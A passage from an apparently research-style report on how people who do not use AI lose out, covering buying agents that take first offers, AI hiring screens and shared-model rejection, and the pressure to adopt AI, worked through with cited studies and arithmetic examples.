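The early results are mixed. DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) reports that the share of appointments still available rose from 7.7% to 11.8% between the end of March and the end of July. Over the same period, the median wait between booking and taking a test grew from 9.0 to 11.1 weeks, which DVSA expected because it had closed the unofficial routes to earlier tests. The effect of the new rules is hard to separate from that of hiring, since the agency had 10.9% more examiners than a year before and carried out a record 197,295 tests in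 July. Jervis (2026), in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, credits the later fall in waiting times to the roughly 2.16 million tests carried out over the past year.

The ban also took help away from learners who struggle to manage a booking themselves. DVSA now plans to let those who need additional support appoint someone to do it for them.

### Buying agents that take the first offer

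A shopper can wait and compare offers, so speed ought to matter less in sales. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found that it mattered a great deal to AI agents. Their team, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants and contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The buying agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives offers and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet every requirement at the lowest price, and the researchers score each purchase as:

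customer's gain = value of the order − price

The value is twice the average price of the requested items, but it drops to zero if the order misses any requirement.

Buying agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, 60% of purchases went to the first offer and 13.3% to the third, a ratio of only 4.5. A business's place in the search results mattered much less, at least to the leading models.

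These percentages show when the winning offers arrived but not how good they were, so we can't use them to work out how much better a late offer would have to be to win. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents effectively exclude even superior late offers. But they also found that when the search returned only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better for their customers than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. The two models could hardly have done so without paying some attention to price.

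The agents did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. If so, accepting early offers harms buyers as well as sellers who respond slowly.

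Every seller in the simulation was an AI agent, so the effect on a human seller is an inference. Suppose the potter competes with two equally good sellers and answers her messages in the evening, hours after their agents have replied. A buyer with no preference for early offers would choose her a third of the time. At GPT-4.1's rate for contractors, she would get 13.3% of the sales, or 0.4 times her fair share, and with most of the other models she would get almost none. Better-written replies wouldn't help her, but an automatic reply with her prices might, even if she wrote it all herself. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may favor early offers less.

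### Bidding for public contracts

Public buyers usually compare bids only after a deadline, so a supplier gains little by answering first. The number of bids is the larger concern. An article in Local Government Lawyer, a British trade publication, warns that AI could lead suppliers to bid more often, leaving buyers with a surge of acceptable bids, many nearly identical, and no more capacity to evaluate them.

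Suppose a small firm that writes its own bids usually faces nine equally good rivals, which gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning each contract. If AI lets every rival bid for twice as many contracts, the firm faces 18 rivals for each one and its chance falls to one in 19, even if the evaluators are fair. The extra bids may also leave evaluators without time to read everything, so a public buyer might turn to AI filters, as employers have. Those filters may have an AI-favoring bias.

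There is little sign so far that AI decides who wins public contracts. The examples in Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) are mostly clerical. Chile's procurement agency uses AI to extract information from PDFs, and Ukraine's procurement system uses machine learning to assign items to standard product categories. But clerical help can be hard to separate from judgment. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, from the US law firm Burr & Forman, argues against using AI even to highlight a proposal's strengths, weaknesses and risks. Where officials weigh quality against price, those findings are essentially the whole basis for the award.

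A buyer could check for bias more easily if it knew which bids AI had helped to write. Malik's *Use of AI in public tenders* describes a UK policy note from March 2024 under which suppliers disclose their use of AI. But disclosure could prejudice evaluators against those bids, as labels did in Haverals and Martin's experiments.

### Sharing a common pool

In a booking system, each slot goes to one person, but with a fishery or a shared budget, everyone loses if users take too much too soon. Researchers study this problem with games in which players draw on a common resource or pay into a common fund.

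*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) used a game in which players harvest apples that grow back only if some remain. Groups of language models tended to strip the orchard within 250 time steps. Human groups then played a version that lasted four times as long and had slower regrowth, and they shared the apples fairly equally. A bot in their orchard tried to take more than its share, and the researchers think the players may have worked together to stop it.

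Models can also contribute as much as people to a shared fund. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.71 tokens, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment. People enforced cooperation mainly by punishing free riders, while the models more often rewarded contributors. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were more likely to free-ride.

Unlike those two comparisons, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) put people and language models in the same groups. Its traffic game had 240 people and 240 seats for GPT agents, divided into 24 groups of 20 players. Each group included 5, 10 or 15 agents and played 40 rounds. If people and agents in mixed traffic respond to warnings as the title describes, people may even have faster journeys than agents. But the researchers didn't tell the agents that people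 were playing, so the game can't show whether agents treat people differently from other agents.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) addresses that question more directly. The researchers divided 64 agents into two groups and had them allocate rewards between their own group and the other, which was described as agents in one condition and as entirely human in another. The paper describes the agents' bias as dependent on what they believe about the other group. However, no people took part, and the agents were dividing rewards rather than sharing a pool that could run out. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) also varied what models believed about their partners, in a public goods game, but it compared "another AI" with "yourself." So there is still very little evidence on whether agents would leave less in a common pool for people than for one another.

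### Which remedy fits?

One way to separate bias from speed and volume is to have human and AI offers arrive at the same moment and in equal numbers. If equally good human offers still lose more often, the evaluator is biased. By this standard, models' preference for AI-written product listings is a bias. The kiln slot and driving test cases don't show bias, since a person who could check as often as the bot would do just as well. The small firm's trouble with extra bids comes from volume.

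The buying agents are biased toward early offers, so they would presumably favor a quick human seller over a slow AI one. In practice, though, this bias would mostly benefit AI sellers because they answer faster. Making the buying agents wait for a deadline before they compare offers would remove that advantage.

The kiln studio could do something similar by collecting requests for a day and drawing lots. Against a single rival, the potter's chance would rise from one in 120 to one in two. But if the rival's bot entered 99 times under different names, the potter's chance would fall to one in 100, so the studio would also have to limit each person to one entry and check identities. DVSA's old system allowed one booking per license number, but the National Audit Office found that it didn't check whether the person booking held the license. More kiln hours, like more examiners, would help everyone,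 however the studio allocated them.

A deadline or a limit on entries doesn't correct an evaluator's preference for AI prose. Some remedies for the advantage of speed could introduce this bias. If the studio asked people to explain in writing why they needed the kiln and had a language model rank the answers, the bot's speed would no longer matter, but a rival with an AI-written explanation might win.

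## How could the total disadvantage across many AI systems be measured?

An auditor who checks AI systems one at a time can miss a disadvantage that carries over from one system to another. Suppose a marketplace's ranking system favors AI-written listings, so a potter without AI help sells fewer bowls than an equally good rival who has it. Both then apply for a loan to buy a kiln. The lender, which never sees the listings, approves 80% of sellers whose sales last year exceeded $20,000 and 30% of the rest, whether or not they use AI.

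In this example, the lender approves 80% of sellers with sales above $20,000 and 30% of the rest. If 60% of assisted sellers pass $20,000 but only 40% of equally good unassisted sellers do, the lender approves 60% of the assisted sellers (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%) and 50% of the unassisted ones (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%). An auditor who compares sellers with equal sales will find that the lender treats them identically. An auditor at the marketplace might discover the biased ranking, but would have no record of the loans people were denied because of it.

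### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a way to measure what both auditors miss. They write about race and gender, but the method also works for AI assistance. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker sees about them is the same. Systemic discrimination is the part of a gap that comes from direct discrimination in other decisions. The two add up:

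total discrimination = average direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

For the kiln loan, the total is 10 percentage points, all of it systemic.

Now suppose the lender also has a language model read each seller's business plan, and the model's bias lowers the approval rate for unassisted sellers with high sales from 80% to 70%. The rate for sellers with low sales stays at 30%. The lender now approves 46% of unassisted sellers, and the total gap is 14 points. The direct bias is 10 points for sellers with high sales and zero for the rest, so its average depends on the share of sellers with high sales. Using the assisted sellers' share, 60%, the direct part is 6 points and the systemic part is 8. Using the unassisted sellers' share, 40%, the parts are 4 and 10. Both splits are valid, and Bohren and colleagues also give a version that takes the midpoint, which here is 5 and 9.

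To measure the total disadvantage, a researcher has to know how much sales affect the lender's decision, as well as the gap each system creates. The marketplace creates a 20-point gap in who reaches $20,000 in sales, and the lender adds a 10-point gap among those who do, but the total gap is 14 points, not the 30 that adding the separate audit results would give.

If the lost sales have left the potter with less money for repayments, the lender is right about the risk, and only fixing the biased ranking would help. But if she would repay as reliably as her rival, her low sales are misleading, and a lender who knew about the bias could allow for it.

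*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) found a similar pattern in real US mortgage data. Financial variables such as income, debt and credit score accounted for 6.1 points of a 7.9-point racial gap in loan denials, so removing lenders' direct discrimination would leave about three-quarters of the gap. The analysis doesn't identify which earlier decisions lowered people's incomes and credit scores, so it can't show how much of the 6.1 points came from discrimination.

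To trace the earlier decision, Bohren and colleagues ran a field experiment, sending fictitious applications to US automotive firms, a group in which previous research had found high levels of racial discrimination. Among applicants with no work experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was only 4 points. But having a previous job raised the chance of a callback by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round made it harder for Black applicants to get that first job. Using these results, data on local job openings and a survey of hiring managers, the researchers estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic and so would not have shown up in an ordinary audit.

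In their other experiment, they put male or female names on fictitious résumés and had a language model write a recommendation letter for each. Hiring managers then rated three sets of applications: male names with the letters for men, female names with those same letters, and female names with the letters for women. Changing only the name made no significant difference. Changing the letter as well made a significant one, with managers assigning the men a 21% higher wage than the women. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from how the model had described the applicants, so an audit that gave everyone the same letter could not have detected it.

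### When every employer rejects the same person

The total also depends on whether decision-makers reject the same people. If five employers each reject 30% of applicants and decide independently, only 0.24% of those who apply to all five get five rejections (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If all five use one model with the same cut-off, 30% do. If they use different models whose scores follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.5, about 5.5% do. An auditor who looked at only one employer would see a 30% rejection rate in all three cases. Rejection by every decision-maker a person approaches is called systemic rejection, and it can happen without any discrimination between groups.

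*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that employers who share an algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. But overall welfare can stay high even if the same few people lose out every time.

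In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed that systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt) had mixed results.

Commercial systems from different companies also fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three such systems on each of 11 datasets. On one speech dataset, the systems misclassified 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Improvements to one system rarely fixed these shared errors. When a system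 improved, errors shared by all three systems made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix.

Some recordings may be harder than others, and Toups and colleagues didn't adjust for difficulty because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another. People also make the same mistakes as one another. When the researchers looked at skin disease diagnoses, dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'.

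### Evidence from real hiring tools

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, examined real decisions by the hiring algorithms of one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model trained on the employer's current staff then recommends the applicant or doesn't, and employers usually reject people without a recommendation. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from 2018 to 2022.

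The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If the decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have got no recommendations. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Only 522 people were in that group, though, so the 4% is about 21 people. One likely reason the same people were rejected repeatedly is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can hurt someone's applications to several employers.

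Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Kline and others, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. Among those with four applications, for example, 29% got no callbacks, compared with a predicted 33%. But Kline and others designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who decide independently will often turn down the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't say how much of the overlap was justified.

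They also reran 495 of the vendor's models on 939 applicants to simulate everyone applying everywhere. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply everywhere. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

Auditors can also miss bias by combining too much data. US regulators look for positions where one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's. Bommasani and colleagues found no racial group below that threshold when they pooled all the positions, but when they checked each position separately, Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of them. An audit of AI-favoring bias would likewise need results for each decision as well as for the whole series of decisions each person faces.

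### Do language models reject the same people?

The pymetrics models scored games, so AI writing help would not have affected their scores. Language models that read résumés also tend to agree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions. They then simulated a market of 20 employers with the same job description, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top-rated quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers' choices had been independent. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job. But the models' errors, measured against human ratings, were also correlated, and more so among the more accurate models. Better models may therefore make systemic rejection more common, even if each one makes fewer mistakes.

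*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that much of this agreement appears in post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The researchers had ten models choose between pairs of applicants for the same job. At least nine of the ten raw models turned down the same applicant in 5.6% of cases, and post-training raised this to 17.3%. Most of the increase seems to come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, but post-training also made most of them less favorable to older applicants. As a result, 20.1% of applicants over 40 were turned down by nearly every model, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

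None of these studies compared applicants who used AI with those who didn't. But if models all tend to favor AI-written text, as Żatuchin found, writing without AI could have the same effect as being over 40 did in Bone and colleagues' study. Researchers could test this by keeping that study's design but varying whether the résumé was written with AI instead of varying the applicant's age.

### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

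The contrast between 0.24% and 30% exaggerates the effect on employment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that the comparison assumes every employer hires everyone above a fixed score, which means there are more jobs when employers use different models. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use the same model or different ones. Even if two employers use the same ranking, when one hires the top candidate, the other moves on to the runner-up.

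In their example, two employers each hire one of three candidates. If the employers share one ranking, a given candidate is left out in two of the six possible orders. If they use separate rankings, the same candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 combinations, which is also one in three.

This works because the rankings in the example are random. If every model marks down unassisted applicants, they are more likely to be left out whether or not employers share a model. Using a variety of models would help them only if the models' biases differed. The argument also applies less well to credit. A lender can often approve everyone above a certain score, so a shared scoring model could reduce the number of people who can borrow at all.

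A shared model could help unassisted people in one way, because sending hundreds of applications with an AI agent helps less if they all get the same score. Kim and colleagues found that when employers chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when all employers used the same model.

### What would a full study look like?

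To measure the total effect of AI assistance, researchers would need to randomly give it to some people and not others, then follow both groups through several AI systems. Suppose they recruit 10,000 people who sell crafts online and are also looking for part-time work. Over two years, they record where each listing ranks, what it sells, which applications lead to interviews and jobs, and who gets a loan. At the end, they compare the two groups' incomes and debts, and how many people in each are still in business.

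If half of each group switched after the first year, the study could also separate direct from systemic effects. With the numbers from the second version of the kiln loan, where the lender's model reads business plans, the results would be:

| AI help in year 1 (listings) | AI help in year 2 (business plan) | Loans approved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | 54% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

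Help with the business plan alone adds 4 points. Help with the listings alone adds 8 because it raises sales, even though the seller applies for the loan without help. Help with both adds 14, because the lender's model favors AI-written plans only when sales are high.

Human judges would also need to rate a sample of the listings, letters and plans without knowing who wrote them, since AI may have improved the texts. Later ratings from customers and employers could show whether the people who got help were the better choice.

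With 10,000 people split into four groups, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 46% versus 50%. Rarer outcomes require far more people. Detecting the difference van Inwegen and colleagues observed, between 3.1% and 3.3% of people finding work, would take about 120,000 people per group.

There seems to be no published study like this. The randomized experiment by van Inwegen and colleagues comes closest. It found that jobseekers with writing help earned 10% higher wages, but it covered a single job site, and two of the researchers were consultants to the site. *Signaling in the Age of AI* found that access to Freelancer's cover-letter tool raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, but it also covered only one site. *Better Together* (2025) shows that researchers can run a large experiment inside a real hiring process. It randomized 34,493 applications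 for one engineering job as they arrived, but it varied how the employer assessed applicants, not whether applicants had help.

### What makes it difficult?

A cheaper study could use existing records instead of an experiment, but researchers rarely know who used AI. Detection software is unreliable, and its errors make the gap between people with and without AI look smaller. If half of all listings are AI-written and a detector misclassifies 15% of each kind, the measured gap will be 70% of the real one.

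Random assignment avoids the need for a detector, but researchers can't stop people from opening ChatGPT at home. If 90% of the group assigned to use AI does so and 60% of the other group does too, the measured effect will be 30% of the real one, and the study will need about 11 times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone followed their assignment. "Using AI" can also mean anything from fixing a comma to generating the whole text, so researchers would have to decide which kind of help to test.

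Marketplaces, employers and lenders hold much of the data. Each has part of a person's record and little reason to share it. Bommasani and colleagues got their data through an agreement with pymetrics that let the company review the paper for confidential information before publication. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from cooperating, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU does for large online platforms. Participants could also share their own records, but those wouldn't include scores that employers and lenders never showed them.

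Another problem is that helping one group may hurt the other. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and half of them get AI help. Without that help, each half would get 50 jobs. If the half with help gets 55 and the other half 45, the gap is ten jobs, but the people without help have lost only five. To measure that loss, researchers could give AI help to a different share of people in each town, then compare the people without help across towns. Crépon and others (2013), whom van Inwegen and colleagues cite, used a clustered experiment of this general kind to study whether labor market policies displace other workers. This design would work less well for online sales, because sellers in every town compete for the same customers.

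The hardest choice may be what to count as equal merit. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary economists who study racial bias in cancer screening. The first compares patients with identical medical files and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second compares patients who gave a nurse the same answers and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large gap against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family history.

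Researchers studying the potter would face the same choice. If they compare her with sellers who have equal sales, the original lender looks fair. If they use sellers whose listings people like equally well, they will also count the effect of the biased ranking. If they use sellers whose bowls are equally good, they will also count sales she loses because her listings really are less clear, which is a disadvantage of working without AI but not a bias. The second comparison also depends on who judges the listings, since shoppers might not agree with research assistants like those in Laurito and colleagues' study.

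## Do these disadvantages push people to hand their affairs to AI agents?

People who lose out because they write without AI can start using it. If enough of them do, though, they may all end up paying for AI that no longer gives any of them an advantage.

### A contest for scarce places

Suppose 1,000 equally good people apply for 100 jobs. The employer fills the jobs by a lottery in which an unassisted application gets one ticket and an AI-assisted one gets 1.5, purely because the evaluator is biased. Let q be the number of jobs per applicant (0.1), w the tickets for an assisted application, and a the share of applicants who use AI. There are then 1 + a(w − 1) tickets per applicant, so the chances of getting a job are:

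chance with AI = qw / [1 + a(w − 1)]

chance without AI = q / [1 + a(w − 1)]

(This ignores a small correction for winners leaving the lottery.)

| Other applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI | Gain from using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Half | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| All | 10% | 6.7% | 3.3 points |

Now suppose a job is worth $2,000 to each applicant, and using AI costs $30 in fees and effort. Before subtracting that cost, the first person to use AI gains $100 on average and the last still gains $67, so everyone adopts it. Each applicant then has the same 10% chance of getting the job as before, but is $30 worse off. This happens whenever the cost is below Vq(1 − 1/w), where V is the value of the job. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, a 2025 model of the market for pre-doctoral research jobs, has a similar result, in which applicants compete away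 the benefits of a tool that makes each of them more productive.

People don't adopt AI if it would cost them more than they would gain. Suppose using AI would cost a fifth of applicants the equivalent of $90, because they consider it dishonest or would need hours to learn it. Once the other four-fifths use it, these applicants would gain only $71 by adopting it, so they don't, and their chance of success falls to 7.1%. Each user is then $16 worse off than in a world without AI, and each non-user is $57 worse off. The non-users bear almost half of the total loss, although they spend nothing.

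Many job seekers have reasons not to use AI. Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) reports a survey in which 67.1% of US students graduating in 2025 said they had not used AI to look for work. Their reasons included ethics (28.9%), lack of expertise (24.6%) and fear that an employer would find out (15.9%). Training could help those who lack expertise, but it wouldn't do much for someone with an ethical objection.

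The pressure depends heavily on the size of the bias. At 1.5 tickets, the pass-rate ratio is 0.67, near the low end of the more cautious range from Xu and colleagues' simulation. At the ratio of 0.93 that van Inwegen and colleagues found for spelling and style software, using AI would be worth at most $15, so nobody with a $30 cost would use it.

The incentive to adopt AI also weakens as its use spreads, from 5 points for the first person to 3.3 for the last. The last person would gain 5 points only if an assisted application were worth two tickets instead of 1.5, which could happen with more AI screening.

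### Does a flood of applications lead to more AI screening?

AI makes applications easier to write, so people can send more of them. Employers who can't read them all may turn to AI screening, and if the screening favors AI-written text, applicants have even more reason to use AI.

Many employers receive more applications than they used to. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from the recruiting firm Ashby showing about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 24 hours instead of eight. HR Dive reports that users of another company's software received an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 in 2024.

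Other figures show less growth. The recruiting software company iCIMS (2025) reported 33 applicants per opening in October 2025, with total applications up 9% on the year before. In April 2026 it had 31 per opening, and application volume was down 10%, according to BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*. These companies have different customers, which may explain why their figures differ so much.

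A weak job market could also explain some of the growth in applications. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports that US hiring was close to a ten-year low, and people who struggle to find work apply for more jobs. The 30% increase is relative to the years before the pandemic, so it includes changes that came before ChatGPT.

The next step in the loop is that more applications give employers a reason to filter them, especially when many are unsuitable. In Hogarth and McCartney's survey of more than 1,000 British HR professionals (*Resourcing and talent planning report 2026*), 58% of employers reported more applications from unsuitable candidates and only 33% reported more from suitable ones. Hiring managers who like AI often say it helps remove low-quality applications, according to FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud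 risks are growing*. In Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report*, 77% of HR teams used AI at least weekly, although only 41% trusted it. Hirevue sells hiring software, and weekly use could mean scheduling interviews rather than screening applicants. But some employers also use AI to conduct interviews, and Walker reports that about 63% of US applicants have had one.

Some applicants are responding to the screening. Indeed's *The Artificial Applicant* (2026) surveyed 1,034 Australian workers and found that 41% used AI to write cover letters or answer application questions. Of those who used AI, 29% said they did so to get their CVs past screening filters. In a survey described by HRO Today, 80% of job seekers said they had changed their writing style because of AI screening, though people can do that without using AI.

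Most of this is help with writing, which is much less than handing one's affairs to an agent. The potter can have a chatbot rewrite her letter and still decide where to send it. A bias toward AI prose gives her no reason to delegate more than the rewriting, but she may need an agent to keep up with rivals who apply for a hundred jobs at a time. In Indeed's survey, 17% of workers used AI tools that generate and submit several applications at once.

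Even if every link in the loop is real, its effects could level off. Suppose a 10% rise in applications leads to enough extra screening that applicants send another 5%, then another 2.5%, and so on. The total increase would level off at 20%. It would keep growing only if each round were at least as large as the one before, and none of these surveys measures how the size changes from round to round.

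Job sites can also slow the loop. LinkedIn told Fortune (2026) that a tool showing people how well they match a job had reduced applications to poor matches by 10% among US Premium subscribers. Freelancer, which introduced an AI cover-letter tool in 2023, limits how many applications people can send. During the period studied in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, free members could send six a month, while a plan at $8.95 a month allowed 100 and included the AI tool. The limit held down volume, but it also gave people who wanted to apply widely a reason to buy the plan with AI.

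### What happens when cover letters stop telling employers much?

A tailored cover letter used to signal a worker's ability because writing one took effort, and able workers found it easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much employers hiring coders on Freelancer valued such letters. Before AI writing tools were common, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. After the tools became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job.

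Galdin and Silbert then used data from before the change to simulate a market with no such signal. Employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often, which is the figure Pagan and colleagues cite, and hired workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers lost much more than the market as a whole, where the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%. That fall was small partly because nobody spent time on letters anymore and partly because the less able workers who got hired tended to have lower costs of doing the job.

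In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye studied what happened when Freelancer introduced its tool. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, probably because employers couldn't see who had used it. Employers relied more on reputation, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. That could help an established freelancer who writes without AI, but it makes things harder for newcomers. The researchers found no change in total hiring.

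In the contest, an employer who ignores cover letters gives every application one ticket, so AI help with the letter no longer gives an advantage. Employers on Freelancer began to adjust within a month. An AI screener may adjust more slowly to how easy tailoring has become, because its preferences can stay the same until someone retrains, re-instructs or replaces it. If so, human employers would tend to weaken the incentive to use AI, while AI screeners would preserve it.

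The signal could also break down completely. In the model in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), applicants can either gain a real understanding of their field or take a shallow route with AI. The recruiter sees how many papers they have written and how they did on a test. In one stable outcome, everyone who has a choice takes the shallow route and the recruiter hires nobody. High-potential applicants find the deeper work worthwhile only if:

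τW ≥ δ

Here W is the value of getting the job, δ is the extra effort the deeper work takes, and τ is the probability that the test catches someone who relied on AI. If W is 10 and δ is 3, the test has to catch at least 30% of the people who relied on AI.

### Would people prefer that nobody used AI?

People sometimes use a product that they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked US college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked the same question assuming other students at the same university were being paid to leave. Finally, they asked about deactivating everyone's account at once. The table shows the average answers of active users.

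| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the participant | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The participant, when others are also being paid to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students, as a single choice | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something to get everyone off the platform, including themselves. The researchers call this a product market trap. When they repeated the experiment with map apps, which do little harm to people who don't use them, users on average wanted everyone to keep the apps. A general dislike of technology therefore probably doesn't fully explain the social media result. The participants may not be typical, because only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part.

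The job contest is the same kind of trap. Once everyone uses AI, an applicant for whom it costs $30 would want $37 to give it up alone, because her chance of winning would fall to 6.7%. But she would pay up to $30 for everyone to give it up.

There is some evidence of this pattern for AI itself. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with parents who could get unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' education. The more other teenagers used AI, the more parents wanted it, and Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that social forces raised what parents would pay by more than 60%. Information about possible harms didn't reduce this demand, but it made parents more likely to support a ban in schools. Hearing about other families' use barely changed parents' opinions of how good the tools were, which suggests that they felt pressure to keep up.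 This is the most direct evidence so far that people adopt AI under pressure, though it concerns parents choosing study tools rather than adults choosing agents.

These parents wanted AI more as others adopted it, whereas in the job contest the gain shrinks as adoption spreads. The parents may have wanted it more because falling behind becomes more painful as non-users become rarer. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Non-User Externalities*, describe how this can turn into a cascade. A person harmed by others' use of a product can often escape the harm by using it too, unlike someone harmed by a factory's smoke, who can't escape it by opening another factory. Each new user can then make things worse for the remaining non-users.

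This kind of trap may also become harder to leave over time. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) presents a model in which heavy delegation makes people worse at checking AI's work, so errors spread even though each person still has reason to delegate.

### Why might people delegate willingly, or refuse?

AI often saves time, so people may want it whatever their rivals do. If AI saved each applicant $10 worth of effort instead of costing $30, everyone in the contest would end up $10 better off. On Freelancer, people submitted most AI-written letters with little or no editing, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to save time. They may have edited too little. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of a job offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted letters, according to Cui and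 colleagues.

Delegation doesn't always hurt other people, either. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three, with help from an AI adviser, an AI coach or an AI delegate that could trade for them. When some players used the delegate, their unassisted partners gained 21.6% more from trading, because the delegate proposed deals that were better for both sides. Both sides can't gain in a contest for a fixed number of jobs, but they could when the potter negotiates with a supplier. Participants were also reluctant to give up control. Only 19% liked the delegate best, while 44% preferred the adviser, although only the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains.

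Hostility to AI-written applications gives people a reason not to use AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that nearly 20% of 600 US hiring managers said they would reject a candidate over an AI-generated résumé or cover letter. If a fifth of employers really did this and could always recognize AI text, the first person to use AI would have an average chance of 12% instead of 15%. The only applicant not using AI would have a 6.7% chance at most employers but near-certain success at the rest, for an average of about 25%. However, employers can't reliably recognize AI text, especially when applicants remove the signs of it. Removing them makes using AI more work without making the applicant any better at the job.

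Many applicants already doubt that AI gives them an edge. In a survey of 3,207 candidates for CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026), the share who had used AI to apply for jobs rose from 46% to 64% in a year. Only 41% thought it improved their chances, while 69% said other people's use of it made it harder to stand out. We would expect this when applicants compete for the same jobs and most of them use AI, although those who refuse to use it would still be worse off for refusing. ZipRecruiter acknowledges that nobody has established a causal link behind the much larger apparent benefit in its *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer*. People who use AI may also search harder or have more sought-after skills.

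### How could researchers tell pressure from choice?

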